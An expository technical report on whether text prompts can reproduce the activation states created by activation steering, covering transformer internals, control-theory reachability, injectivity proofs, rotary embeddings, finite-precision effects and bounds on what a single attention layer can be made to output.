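# Activation states no prompt can reach: the limits of controlling language models by prompting

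## What it means for a prompt to reach a state

A large language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. Most people control such a model by prompting, which means adding instructions, examples or context to the text they want continued. Researchers with access to the model's internals can use a more direct method, activation steering, which adds a chosen vector (a list of numbers) to the values the model computes while it runs. Both methods can change the model's output without changing the model itself. But only so many sequences of words exist to serve as prompts, whereas a vector can take any value. Steering may therefore create internal states that no prompt produces, and researchers disagree about whether that is why it works.

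Stating exactly what a prompt can reach requires some knowledge of how a model turns text into numbers and a few definitions from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs change a system's state.

### From text to probabilities

A model first splits text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones from a fixed vocabulary. The Falcon models have a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, according to *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023). Each token has an embedding, a vector of fixed length *d* whose values come from training.

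Nearly all current language models are transformers. In the compact account that Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, give of the arithmetic, every position in the text carries a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the embedding of the token at that position. Each layer then adds two things to it: the output of an attention step and the output of a small feedforward network. With $h^{(\ell)}$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$,

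$$a = h^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{ATT}_\ell\big(h^{(\ell-1)}\big), \qquad h^{(\ell)} = a + \mathrm{FFN}_\ell(a).$$

A hidden state, or activation, is the vector at one position after one layer. The feedforward network processes each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions, so a prompt can affect later text only through attention.

Attention is a weighted average. From the hidden state at each position *j* the layer computes, by multiplying with learned matrices, a query $Q_j$, a key $K_j$ and a value $V_j$. The output at position *i* is

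$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij} V_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big(Q_i \cdot K_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}\big)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\big(Q_i \cdot K_m / \sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}\big)},$$

where $d_{\text{key}}$ is the length of a key. The weights are positive and sum to one, and the condition $j \le i$ means that a position draws only on itself and on earlier positions. Suppose two tokens have scores (the terms inside the exponential) of 2 and 0. Their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Put a prompt token with a score of 2 in front, and the weights become 0.47 for the prompt token, 0.47 and 0.06. The prompt has pulled the average towards its own value vector and diluted the rest, and it has done so without touching a single learned matrix. Real layers compute several such averages side by side, called heads, and add up the results.

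After the last layer, a linear map turns the hidden state at the final position into one score per vocabulary token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The program then either draws the next token at random from these probabilities or, under greedy decoding, takes the most probable one. It appends that token to the text and runs again until it produces a stop token. Much of the theory assumes greedy decoding because it makes the process deterministic.

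### Four ways to control a fixed model

Suppose someone asks a model for a note telling a colleague that a meeting has moved to Thursday. By default, the model opens with "Hi", but the person running the system wants formal notes that open with "Dear". Four kinds of control leave the model's weights unchanged, and they differ in how much access to the model they require.

A hard prompt consists of real tokens, such as "Reply in formal English", and anyone with a text box can use one.

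A soft prompt replaces the tokens with trained vectors that need not match the embedding of any word. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021), a single block of these vectors goes in front of the embedded input. To get formal notes, the operator would collect examples of them and adjust the vectors by gradient descent until the frozen model gave those examples high probability. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) describe this as a change of alphabet, from a finite vocabulary for each element of a hard prefix to a continuous space for each element of a soft one. Their test models predicted coin flips and had only two tokens, so there were 64 possible hard prefixes of length six. A trained soft prefix of the same length gave better predictions than the best of these, which they found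 by exhaustive search.

In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) train vectors for every layer instead of the input alone. *Discourse-Aware Soft Prompting for Text Generation* (2021) explains that these vectors enter attention as additional keys and values. The hidden states at the prefix positions are free parameters, while the model computes those at the text's own positions in the usual way. A soft prompt sets only the input embeddings, so it affects later layers only through the model's computation. Li and Liang argue that free embeddings are strictly more expressive than real words, and less expressive than vectors at all layers.

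Activation steering writes into the positions of the text itself. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, define it by the formula

$$\tilde h_i = F(\tilde h_{<i}, s_i) + \lambda v.$$

Here *F* is the model's ordinary computation of the hidden state at position *i* in the chosen layer, from the token $s_i$ and the hidden states before it; *v* is the steering vector; and the number $\lambda$ is the steering strength. The tildes mark steered states. They appear on the right-hand side too, because each new state depends on earlier ones that already carry the added vector. The usual recipe for *v* is a difference of means,

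$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x \in D_+} h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{y \in D_-} h(y),$$

where $h(x)$ is the hidden state at the last token of prompt *x*. For the meeting note, $D_+$ would hold formally worded prompts and $D_-$ casual ones. A positive $\lambda$ then pushes towards formality and a negative one away from it.

A method with more access to a model's activations can have fewer numbers to set. A steering vector for one layer has *d* entries. A prefix of *n* vectors in a model with *L* layers has $L \times n \times d$ entries, according to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025).

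Fine-tuning is the standard comparison. It updates the weights, so it changes *F* itself, while the other four methods change only what *F* works on. It also requires a full copy of the model for every task, and Li and Liang proposed prefixes largely to avoid this. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys the same subject from an engineering perspective and groups the interventions in a similar way, into changes to inputs, parameters and activations.

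### Reachable sets, from thermostats to text

Control theory describes a system by its state, the control input that someone applies to it, a rule for how the state changes, and a readout, which is whatever an observer measures. In a room with a thermostat the state is the temperature, the input is the heater's setting and the readout is the number on the thermometer. The reachable set from a starting state $x_0$ is everything that some allowed input can bring about:

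$$\mathcal{R}(x_0) = \{\, x : \text{some input sequence takes the system from } x_0 \text{ to } x \,\}.$$

The reachable set of outputs is defined the same way, with readouts in place of states. A system is controllable if it can reach every target in a stated set from every starting state. For example, if a heater can hold a room anywhere between 5 and 30 degrees on a winter day, the room is controllable over that range. Even a better thermostat would not make it controllable over a range that includes minus 10.

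To apply this to language models, Bhargava and colleagues take the state to be the entire token sequence so far. At each step, an input token is added to the sequence or, if there is no input, the model adds a token of its own. The state therefore grows with every step and changes in discrete jumps, and the user and the model take turns adding to it. An aircraft's state, by contrast, is a fixed list of quantities such as position and speed, and the pilot's input acts on them at the same time as the wind. Because a user could "reach" any output by typing it, Bhargava and colleagues count only what the model generates after the prompt ends.

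*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer time step, equal to one turn of a conversation. One of its tasks is similar to the meeting note. The user requests a story with a chosen formality between 0 and 1, and the readout is the score that a separate neural network gives the story. If the score misses the requested value, the user gives feedback in a follow-up message that states both values. An instruction that is fixed in advance and not adjusted to the result is open-loop control. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) places earlier work on prompt engineering in this category.

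With the weights fixed, the token sequence determines the hidden state at every layer and position, so a hidden state can also serve as a readout, like the probabilities and the formality score. We therefore have to specify the readout before we can answer whether a prompt can reach a given state.

### Four targets for one prompt

In arguments about prompting and steering, people conflate at least four targets. In each row of the table, the operator has already steered the model towards formality and wants to know whether a prompt could have worked instead.

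| Target | What the prompt must achieve | In the meeting note |
|---|---|---|
| Exact state | The same hidden state, in every coordinate | Some text yields precisely the vector that steering produced at a given layer and position |
| Nearby state | A hidden state within a stated distance | Some text comes as close to the steered vector as two formal rewordings of one request come to each other |
| Output distribution | The same probabilities for the next token | "Dear" gets 70 per cent and "Hi" 2 per cent, as under steering, and every other token matches too |
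| Behaviour | Text with a measured property | A formality scorer rates the finished note above 0.9 |

An exact state is a single point in a space with *d* dimensions, and a prompt that produces it is a preimage of that state. Falcon's vocabulary allows about 10<sup>48</sup> ten-token prompts and vastly more longer ones, but all prompts can be listed one by one, and so can the states they produce. A list of points has zero volume in a continuous space, so with probability one, a vector drawn at random has no preimage. Steering vectors are not drawn at random, so the same conclusion for steered states needs a proof, which Mishra and colleagues provide.

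The same counting argument applies to any continuous readout. Cheng and colleagues call this the discrete bottleneck. Formality scores range over a continuum, but prompts can produce only a countable set of them, so no prompt can produce most values between 0 and 1 exactly. This makes no practical difference to someone who wants a formal note. Cheng and colleagues accept any score within a tolerance $\gamma$ of the target, 0.1 in the formality experiments, so a prompt's score only has to fall within a small interval.

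Output distributions fall between the two. Matching every probability exactly is another single-point target and faces the same obstacle, and Bhargava and colleagues list control of the whole distribution as an open problem. They test an easier target, the token produced under greedy decoding. Any distribution in which "Dear" is the most probable token will produce "Dear", whether its probability is 70 per cent or 30, so a huge region of possible distributions meets the condition.

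Reaching one target guarantees reaching another only in some cases. Two texts with the same last-layer hidden state at their final position have the same next-token probabilities, because the output map uses nothing else. A match at a single position in a middle layer guarantees much less, because later layers mix in hidden states from other positions, which may differ. Failing to reach one target implies even less about the others. Bhargava and colleagues point out that reaching a state is neither necessary nor sufficient for reaching an output, and what matters most here is that it is not necessary. The prompt "Reply in formal English" may well produce a note that scores above 0.9 without reproducing the steered hidden state anywhere.

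Whether a prompt can reach a state depends as much on the allowed inputs as on the target. Mishra and colleagues allow any text as the prompt and compare activations at any position, so their negative answer covers every text prompt. Bhargava and colleagues fix a starting text and search for at most ten tokens to put in front of it. If that search fails, a longer prefix or a better search might still have succeeded.

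### Unreachable and off-manifold

Researchers often picture the hidden states of natural text as lying near a thin curved surface, or manifold, inside the much larger space of possible vectors. Mishra and colleagues write that steering pushes the residual stream "off the manifold", by which they mean, and prove, that no prompt produces the steered state exactly. But the phrase suggests a separate claim, that the steered state lies far from any state natural text produces. This report calls a state unreachable if it has no preimage, however close it is to states that prompts do produce, and off-manifold if it lies far from the region natural text occupies, by some stated measure of distance.

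Being reachable is different from being close to the states that ordinary prose produces. If we add a random vector with a strength of one billionth to the hidden state from the casual request for a meeting note, the result almost surely has no preimage, meaning that no prompt produces exactly that state. It is still so close to the original that the note will be as casual as before. A prompt of several hundred random punctuation marks produces a state that is reachable by definition, but that state may be far from those of ordinary prose.

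The two claims also need different evidence. A proof can establish that a state is unreachable, but no finite search over long prompts can. Showing that a state is off-manifold requires a sample of natural text, a distance and a threshold, and changing any of these can change the result. Genewein and colleagues make both claims about soft prefixes, which they say produce "off-distribution internal states" and move activations in ways that hard tokens cannot. Mishra and colleagues prove only unreachability for steering, and they leave for future work how close steered states are to natural prompts. That gap matters because unreachability alone cannot explain why steering works. The nudge of one billionth leads to an unreachable state without changing the note, while a push strong enough to turn "Hi" into "Dear" also leads to an unreachable state and does change it.

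## The case that steering reaches states no prompt can

All prompts can be put in a list, along with the states they produce. Mishra and colleagues call the rest of the activation space "holes". The listed states take up no volume, because we can surround the state of the *n*-th prompt with a ball of volume $\varepsilon/2^n$. The balls cover every reachable state, and their volumes add up to at most $\varepsilon$, which can be as small as we like.

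This is not yet enough, because a steering vector is usually computed from reachable states. Whole numbers take up no length on the number line, yet adding the difference between two of them to a third always gives another whole number, as in 7 + (5 − 3) = 9. If hidden states behaved the same way, adding a difference of means to one reachable state could produce exactly another reachable state. Mishra and colleagues rule this out by adapting a method from *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025), which proved that two different prompts almost surely never produce the same state.

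### Why two prompts almost never share a state

The method holds two prompts *s* and *s′* fixed and treats the model's weights $\theta$ as the variable. Let $h(s;\theta)$ be the hidden state at the last token of *s*. The squared distance

$$g(\theta) = \lVert h(s;\theta) - h(s';\theta)\rVert^2$$

is zero exactly when the two prompts collide, so we need to know how many settings of the weights make it zero.

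The answer depends on *g* being real-analytic, meaning that around every point it equals a convergent power series. Polynomials and exponentials have this property, and sums, products, compositions and quotients preserve it as long as no denominator reaches zero. A transformer is built almost entirely from such functions. Matrix products are polynomials, softmax is a quotient of exponentials, and layer normalisation, which rescales each state to a standard size, divides by a square root that a small constant keeps above zero. Only the activation function, the nonlinear curve inside the feedforward network, might not be analytic. Nikolaou and colleagues looked up the activation functions of 18 models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and all of them are analytic.

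A model with a single weight *w* shows why it matters that the activation function is analytic. If one prompt produces the state $w$ and another produces $w^2$, the two states are equal only when *w* is 0 or 1. A weight drawn from a bell curve centered at zero has probability zero of being exactly either value. The older activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is not analytic. If the prompts produce $\max(0, w)$ and $\max(0, 2w)$, the states are equal for every negative *w*, which is half of all draws.

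Analytic functions cannot behave like the ReLU example. Near a zero at $w = a$, such a function equals $c_1(w-a) + c_2(w-a)^2 + \dots$. If any coefficient is nonzero, the first nonzero term is larger than all later ones combined when $w$ is close enough to $a$, so there is no other zero nearby. If every coefficient is zero, the function vanishes on an interval around $a$, and overlapping power series extend this to the whole line. So an analytic function of one variable either vanishes everywhere or has isolated zeros, whose total length is zero. With more weights, we can divide the space into parallel lines and apply this result to each. Unless the function is zero everywhere, the lines made up entirely of zeros take up no volume, by the same argument in one dimension fewer. The remaining lines contain only isolated zeros, so the function's whole zero set has measure zero (no volume).

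Nikolaou and colleagues then need only one setting of the weights, called a witness, at which *g* is not zero. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, they set all the layer weights to zero. The final state is then the last token's embedding plus a vector for its position, and they choose these vectors so that the sum differs between the two prompts. If the prompts differ only in earlier tokens, they set one attention head to put nearly all its attention on the first mismatch and copy that token's value to the last position. The witness would be useless as a language model, but one nonzero value is enough to show that *g* is zero almost nowhere. The context window, the longest text a model accepts, allows only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the probability that even one pair collides is also zero.

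After any finite number of gradient descent steps, the weights still have probability zero of lying in the collision set. Each step sends $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta)$, where *L* is the training loss and $\eta$ the step size. This map is also analytic, and it is locally invertible outside a set of measure zero, so it cannot flatten a region of weights that has volume into one that has none. The theorem covers step sizes between 0 and 1 and any choice of training batches. Developers usually train large models with Adam, which rescales each step using running averages of past gradients, so the argument must be extended to cover those models.

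Someone who sets the weights by hand can still produce collisions, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the result from hidden states to the output layer, which is also analytic, so that two different prompts almost surely give different next-token probabilities.

### Three kinds of steering vector

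Two simplifications make the steering theorems easier to follow. Attention only looks backwards, so the state at position *i* of a text is the last-token state of its first *i* tokens, and we can compare whole texts instead of positions. And if the vector enters at one layer while the text stays fixed, all the layers below run as usual. The steered state at that layer is then simply $h(s) + \lambda v$, and a prompt *s′* reproduces it when

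$$h(s') = h(s) + \lambda v.$$

Mishra and colleagues first fix the two texts and draw both the weights and the vector at random from distributions with a density. Their collision function is the squared distance between the two sides of this equation, as a function of both $\theta$ and *v*. To show that it is not zero everywhere, they set *v* to zero, which reduces it to *g*, already known to be nonzero somewhere.

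A more direct argument gives a stronger result, which holds for any fixed weights. A match with *s′* requires *v* to equal $(h(s') - h(s))/\lambda$, a single point, and a vector drawn from a density has probability zero of equalling it. There are only countably many pairs of texts, so the probability that any pair matches is also zero. The argument doesn't depend on how the model was trained, what activation function it uses or whether it is a transformer. The conclusion therefore holds for random vectors, at least in exact arithmetic.

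In the theorem on difference-of-means vectors, by contrast, only the initial weights are random. The contrast sets $D_+$ and $D_-$ and the two texts are fixed. The vector depends on the weights, so it changes whenever the states do, and sometimes these changes cancel exactly. Suppose that $D_+$ contains only a formal request for the meeting note and $D_-$ only a casual one. Adding their difference to the casual request's state at strength 1 gives the formal request's state, whatever the weights are. Mishra and colleagues therefore require at least two prompts in each set. They also assume that the prompts vary in length and that neither set has a position where all its prompts share a token.

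Their witnesses, worked at strength 1, depend on how the two texts differ. Suppose *s* has length *i* and *s′* has a different length *k*. They zero out everything except two linearly independent position vectors, $P_i$ and $P_k$, so that a text's state depends only on its length. Let $\zeta_n$ be the share of prompts in $D_+$ with length *n* minus the share in $D_-$. The collision function becomes

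$$\lVert (1-\zeta_k)P_k - (1+\zeta_i)P_i \rVert^2,$$

which is zero only if every prompt in $D_+$ has length *k* and every prompt in $D_-$ has length *i*. The assumption about lengths has to exclude this. As worded, it asks for a pair of prompts "in $D_+$ and $D_-$" with different lengths, and it does its job only if we take that to mean a pair within one set.

If *s* and *s′* have the same length but different last tokens, the witness gives those two tokens perpendicular embeddings and sets the rest to zero. A collision would then require every prompt in $D_+$ to end in the last token of *s′* and every prompt in $D_-$ to end in the last token of *s*. If *s* and *s′* differ only before the last token, the witness reuses the attention head that points to the first mismatch. Mishra and colleagues only outline the argument for this case. They write out some of the terms of *v* and appeal to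 the assumptions for the rest.

Finally, they consider an adversary who picks the vector to force a match. Given two texts, the adversary sets $v^* = h(s') - h(s)$, so the steered state on *s* equals the natural state on *s′*. Each text then grows by one token, to *s*⁺ and *s′*⁺, and the same vector stays in place. A second match requires

$$h(s'^{+}) - h(s^{+}) = h(s') - h(s).$$

Again, only the initial weights are random. For texts of different lengths, the witness keeps only position vectors, so the two sides of the equation differ. For texts of equal length, it uses the attention head again. The second match therefore almost surely fails. An adversary with a new vector for every position could maintain the match, but that amounts to copying in the states of *s′* one at a time.

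### Start tokens and chat templates

The assumption about shared tokens often fails, although Mishra and colleagues write that their assumptions hold for all practical contrast sets. Many models put the same start token in front of every prompt. Chat models also wrap each request in a template that ends with the same markers, the last of which open the model's reply. Researchers often read off a steering vector at the end of the prompt. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) lists the final non-padding token as a standard choice in work on refusal. In a templated prompt, that token is part of the template, so it is the same for formal and casual requests.

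The proof works under a weaker assumption than the one it states. The witness for different last tokens can fail only if all of $D_+$ ends in one token and all of $D_-$ in another. With a template, both sets end in the same token, so the difference of means is zero under the witness, and the steered state stays at one embedding while the candidate is at the other. But two requests in the same template also share a last token, so when their lengths match too, they fall under the case that the appendix only outlines.

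A different witness removes both assumptions. Every collision in the last two theorems is a linear relation

$$\sum_p c_p\, h(p) = 0$$

among the states of finitely many different texts, with coefficients that do not depend on the weights. For a difference of means, the coefficient is 1 for *s′*, −1 for *s*, $-\lambda/|D_+|$ for each prompt in $D_+$ and $+\lambda/|D_-|$ for each in $D_-$, added together where a text occurs twice. With two or more prompts in each set and none in both, these cannot all cancel, whatever nonzero strength the operator uses. For the forced match, the coefficients are 1, −1, −1 and 1 on the four texts, and they do not all cancel either.

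Suppose such a relation held for every setting of the weights. Choose a first attention step that separates the texts involved, so that the feedforward network receives a different vector $z_p$ for each, and let the later layers add nothing. A single unit of the feedforward network contributes $\varphi(w \cdot z_p + b)$, where $\varphi$ is the activation function and *w* and *b* are weights. The relation would have to hold with this unit switched off and with it switched on, so the unit's contributions would satisfy it on their own:

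$$\sum_p c_p\, \varphi(w\cdot z_p + b) = 0 \quad \text{for all } w \text{ and } b.$$

We scale *w* by a number *t*, differentiate *k* times and set *t* to zero, which gives $\varphi^{(k)}(b)\sum_p c_p a_p^k = 0$, with $a_p = w\cdot z_p$. An activation function such as GELU is not a polynomial, so for every *k* there is some *b* where $\varphi^{(k)}(b)$ is nonzero, and the sum $\sum_p c_p a_p^k$ must therefore be zero for every $k \ge 0$. We can pick *w* so that the $a_p$ all differ, in which case the sums can all be zero only if every coefficient $c_p$ is zero. That contradicts the previous paragraph, so some setting of the weights breaks the relation and serves as a witness. A similar calculation works for the gated feedforward networks in Llama and Qwen.

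The theorem on difference-of-means vectors thus holds for templated prompts. It also holds for all choices of contrast set at once, because there are only countably many finite sets of texts and countably many steering strengths that can be written as a finite decimal. The only remaining requirement is that attention can distinguish the texts.

### Rotary position embeddings

The witnesses in both papers use a position vector that the model adds to each token's embedding, as GPT-2 does. The three models that Mishra and colleagues tested, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, use rotary embeddings. These rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so attention scores depend on how far apart two tokens are. They add no position vector to the residual stream, and they leave the values $V_j$ that attention averages unrotated.

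This matters when a text is one token repeated, with no start token in front. At the first layer, every position has the same embedding and therefore the same value vector. Rotation changes the attention weights, but a weighted average of identical vectors is the same vector under any weights. The feedforward network then produces the same output at every position, so the positions remain identical through all the layers. The texts "a", "a a" and "a a a" therefore all end in the same hidden state. For these prompts, *g* is zero for every setting of the model's weights, so no witness exists and the injectivity theorem fails for rotary models that allow such prompts.

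The steering theorems then fail too. Let $v^*$ be the state of "a a a" minus the state of "b b b". Adding $v^*$ to the state of "b b b" gives the natural state of "a a a", and the two continue to match at every later position while both texts keep repeating. For a difference of means, let $D_+$ contain "a" and "a a", and let $D_-$ contain "b" and "b b". The averages are the states of "a" and "b", so steering "b b b" at strength 1 gives the state of "a". Each set has two prompts of different lengths, so only the rule against shared tokens excludes this example, and start tokens break that rule.

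Different texts also become separable again if every text begins with a start token that occurs nowhere else. For two texts of different lengths, all attention scores can be zero, so that attention takes a plain average. If the start token has a value of 1 and every other token 0, a text of *n* tokens then yields 1/*n*. For two texts of the same length, all tokens can have the same query and the same key before rotation. In the standard design one pair of coordinates turns by one radian per position, so a token $\delta$ places back can receive an attention weight proportional to $e^{\alpha\cos\delta}$, where the model's weights set $\alpha$. No two whole numbers $\delta \ge 0$ have the same cosine, so if the texts have different tokens at some distance back, and those tokens have different values, the averages differ for at least one $\alpha$.

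That supplies the missing step, and the witness built from the feedforward network completes the proof. Both theorems therefore hold for rotary models that read a start token, without the assumptions on the contrast sets. The counterexamples still apply when such a model reads text without a start token, but they involve strings that nobody would use for steering.

### Finite precision

This argument assumes exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers with a limited number of bits. A computer can therefore store only finitely many settings of a model's weights, and a finite set has measure zero. A result that holds for almost all weights could thus fail for every set of weights that anyone has ever run. Mishra and colleagues say that their theorem does not cover quantization, the practice of storing a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory, and leave the conditions for collisions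 under quantization to future work. But ordinary 16-bit arithmetic is already coarse enough to raise the problem.

Consider a hidden state with 2,048 coordinates, the size in Llama-3.2-1B, which they tested. At 16 bits per coordinate, the state is a string of 32,768 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries $\log_2 128{,}000 \approx 16.97$ bits, and

$$\frac{32{,}768}{16.97} \approx 1{,}931.$$

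At 1,932 tokens there are more prompts than possible states, so some prompts must produce the same state, and the map from prompts to states is not injective on this hardware. Prompts of that length fit easily into the model's context window of about 131,000 tokens. The argument from volume also fails, because it relies on countably many prompts being unable to cover a continuum of states, and here the number of states is finite. If 2,000-token prompts were spread evenly over all the bit strings, about $2^{1{,}164}$ prompts would map to each string, including any steered state.

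Counting alone therefore cannot rule out a preimage on real hardware, but it cannot establish one either, because the states that prompts produce may not be spread evenly. The count is also less favourable to prompting when the match must cover more than one position. Reproducing steered states at 100 consecutive positions means matching 100 times as many bits, so a prompt would need about 193,000 tokens, which is more than the context window holds.

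On a computer, however, a very weakly steered state certainly has a preimage, because rounding removes the change. In the common bfloat16 format, the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.003 to a coordinate of 1 gives 1 again. If every coordinate of $\lambda v$ is this small relative to the matching coordinate of the state, the steered state is bit for bit the original, and the original prompt produces it. Whether two states match exactly can also depend on how the prompts are run. Mishra and colleagues found that processing prompts in batches introduces small numerical differences, and they obtained distances of exactly zero only when they ran inputs one at a time.

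Searches for collisions have found none. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and every pair was much further apart than their collision threshold of $10^{-6}$. They then appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest states and compared the results, more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again found no collisions. Storing the weights at 8 or 4 bits produced none either. Accidental matches between natural prompts therefore look very rare. This is much weaker evidence about steering, because every state compared came from a prompt, and because even 343 billion pairs are a negligible share of those that long prompts allow. Mishra and colleagues tried to recover prompts from steered states with SipIt, Nikolaou and colleagues' inversion algorithm, and it failed, including on a 4-bit model.

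With finite precision, distance matters more than exact equality. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) applies this idea to injectivity. It restates the measure-zero result, then measures how far apart a model keeps the states of different prompts, a margin that non-analytic distortions can change. There are so many long prompts that one could well produce a steered state that lies within rounding error of natural states. No prompt can produce a state far outside the region that prompts reach, whatever the precision, but showing that a steered state lies that far out requires a bound on how far a prompt can move the model's states.

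## Mathematical limits on how far a prompt can move a model

Each successful prompt shows that one more output is reachable, so a search for prompts can only establish a lower bound on the size of the reachable set. Nosrati and colleagues contrast these lower bounds with theoretical upper bounds for attention, which must hold for every prompt, including untried ones.

### The Self-Attention Control Theorem

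Bhargava and colleagues prove an upper bound for a single attention layer. The layer reads *k* prompt vectors, which the operator chooses, and *m* vectors of fixed text, and the theorem concerns its outputs at the positions of the fixed text. Pick one of these positions. Let *g* be the sum of the exponentiated scores it gives to the fixed tokens, and *D* the same sum for the prompt tokens. If $y_0$ is the layer's output there without a prompt, and $\bar u$ is the weighted average of the prompt's value vectors, then the output with the prompt is

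$$y = \frac{g}{g+D}\,y_0 + \frac{D}{g+D}\,\bar u.$$

The prompt shrinks the old output and adds a contribution of its own.

Now suppose that the operator wants the output $y^*$. We can split each vector into a part parallel to $y^*$ and a part perpendicular to it, which we mark with $\perp$. The output can equal $y^*$ only if its perpendicular part is zero, which requires

$$g\,y_{0,\perp} + D\,\bar u_\perp = 0.$$

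Shrinking the old output cannot achieve this, because *g* is always positive. The prompt has to add a component that points the opposite way and is large enough to cancel the old one.

Two things limit the size of that component. The first is the length of the prompt's value vectors, which is at most $\sigma_v M_u$. Here $M_u$ is the length of the longest prompt vector allowed, and $\sigma_v$ is the largest singular value of the value matrix, meaning the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The second is the attention that prompt tokens can attract. A dot product never exceeds the product of the two lengths, so no prompt token can score above

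$$\alpha = \frac{\sigma_q\,\sigma_{\text{key}}\,M_u M_x}{\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}},$$

where $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_{\text{key}}$ are the largest singular values of the query and key matrices and $M_x$ is the length of the longest fixed-text vector. *D* is therefore at most $ke^\alpha$. Putting both limits into the cancellation condition gives the theorem. The target is unreachable if, at any position of the fixed text,

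$$\lVert y_{0,\perp}\rVert > k\gamma, \qquad \gamma = \frac{e^{\alpha}\sigma_v M_u}{g}.$$

A text whose tokens attend strongly to one another has a large *g*, which lowers the threshold and excludes more targets. Bhargava and colleagues' formula implies that a larger *g* makes outputs harder to reach, although they remark in their appendix that it may make them easier. They state the theorem for bidirectional attention. In a language model, *g* includes only the fixed tokens up to the chosen position, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

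In a small example, a position has four fixed tokens that all score 0, so *g* is 4. If $\alpha$ and all vector lengths and singular values are 1, then $\gamma = e/4 \approx 0.68$. A single prompt token cannot cancel a perpendicular component longer than 0.68, so the theorem excludes every target that requires this. With two tokens, the threshold rises to 1.36. But $y_0$ is an average of vectors no longer than 1, so its perpendicular part is also at most 1 long, and the theorem no longer excludes any target.

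The same thing happens in general once the prompt is as long as the fixed text. Suppose the longest prompt vector and the longest text vector have the same length *M*. The fixed tokens cannot score above $\alpha$ either, so $g \le me^\alpha$ and

$$k\gamma = \frac{k e^\alpha \sigma_v M}{g} \;\ge\; \frac{k}{m}\,\sigma_v M.$$

The perpendicular part of $y_0$ is at most $\sigma_v M$ long. Once the number of prompt tokens, *k*, reaches the number of tokens in the fixed text, *m*, the threshold is at least $\sigma_v M$, so no target can exceed it. For a fixed text of 20 tokens, the theorem can therefore rule out a target only if the prompt has 19 tokens or fewer.

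In real models the theorem is usually much weaker still, because $\alpha$ appears in an exponent. Consider a layer whose inputs have 2,048 coordinates of typical size 1, so each input has length about 45. With a key length of 64 and singular values of 1, $\alpha$ is 2,048/8 = 256, and $e^{256}$ is about $10^{111}$. Unless the fixed tokens attend to each other with scores of a similar size, the threshold is far too high for the theorem to exclude anything, even for a one-token prompt. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose when a few singular values are much larger than the others.

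One could tighten the bound by replacing $\alpha$ with the highest score that a prompt token can get from the given query. For a hard prompt in the first layer, that means computing the score of every token in the vocabulary. A soft prompt can get a higher score, since the operator can point its vectors in whichever direction scores highest for that query. The theorem also covers soft prompts, because its proof uses only the lengths of the prompt vectors and doesn't require them to match real tokens. Most current models rescale every state to a standard size before attention, which caps the length of a soft prompt's vectors whatever the operator chooses. Prefix tuning sets keys and values directly, so a similar bound would need separate caps on their lengths.

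The theorem covers one attention layer, without the feedforward network or the residual stream. In the second layer, the states at the positions of the fixed text depend on the prompt, so $y_0$ and *g* are no longer fixed. Bhargava and colleagues leave open the analysis of several layers with nonlinear steps between them.

### Averages and subtraction

The theorem also tests only the direction of a target. Suppose $y^*$ points the same way as $y_0$ but is a thousand times as long. Its perpendicular part is zero, so the theorem does not rule out this target, even though an average cannot be longer than the longest vector that goes into it.

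An attention head's output always lies in the convex hull of its value vectors, which is the set of all their weighted averages. In two dimensions, the hull is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the vectors, plotted as points. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) proves that a head with fixed value vectors can produce every point of the hull if its queries and keys can produce every set of weights.

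In the first layer of a model with rotary embeddings, a value vector depends only on the token it comes from. A first-layer head's output is a weighted average of these vectors, so no hard prompt of any length can push it outside their convex hull, which for Falcon's vocabulary would have at most 65,536 corners. The furthest a prompt can push the output in a given direction *v* is also easy to compute, since it can't exceed the largest value of $v \cdot V_t$ over all tokens *t*, where $V_t$ is the value vector of token *t*.

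A steering vector added to the head's output can cross this boundary. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens: a neutral one with value vector (0, 0), a formal one with (1, 0) and a casual one with (0, 1). The head puts weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 on them, so its output is (0.3, 0.3). The steering vector is the formal value minus the casual one, (1, −1).

| Steering strength | Output | Neutral weight | Formal weight | Casual weight |
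|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 | (1.3, −0.7) | 0.4 | 1.3 | −0.7 |

At a strength of 0.2, a prompt could produce the same output as steering by drawing attention from the casual token to the formal one. At a strength of 1, matching the steered output would require a negative weight on the casual token, which softmax cannot produce. The closest any prompt can come is (1, 0), which is 0.76 away from the steered output. A prompt can at most make this head ignore casual words, whereas steering can subtract them. In a real head, which has far more tokens than dimensions, many sets of weights can produce the same output. A steered output then lies outside the hull only if every such set includes a negative weight.

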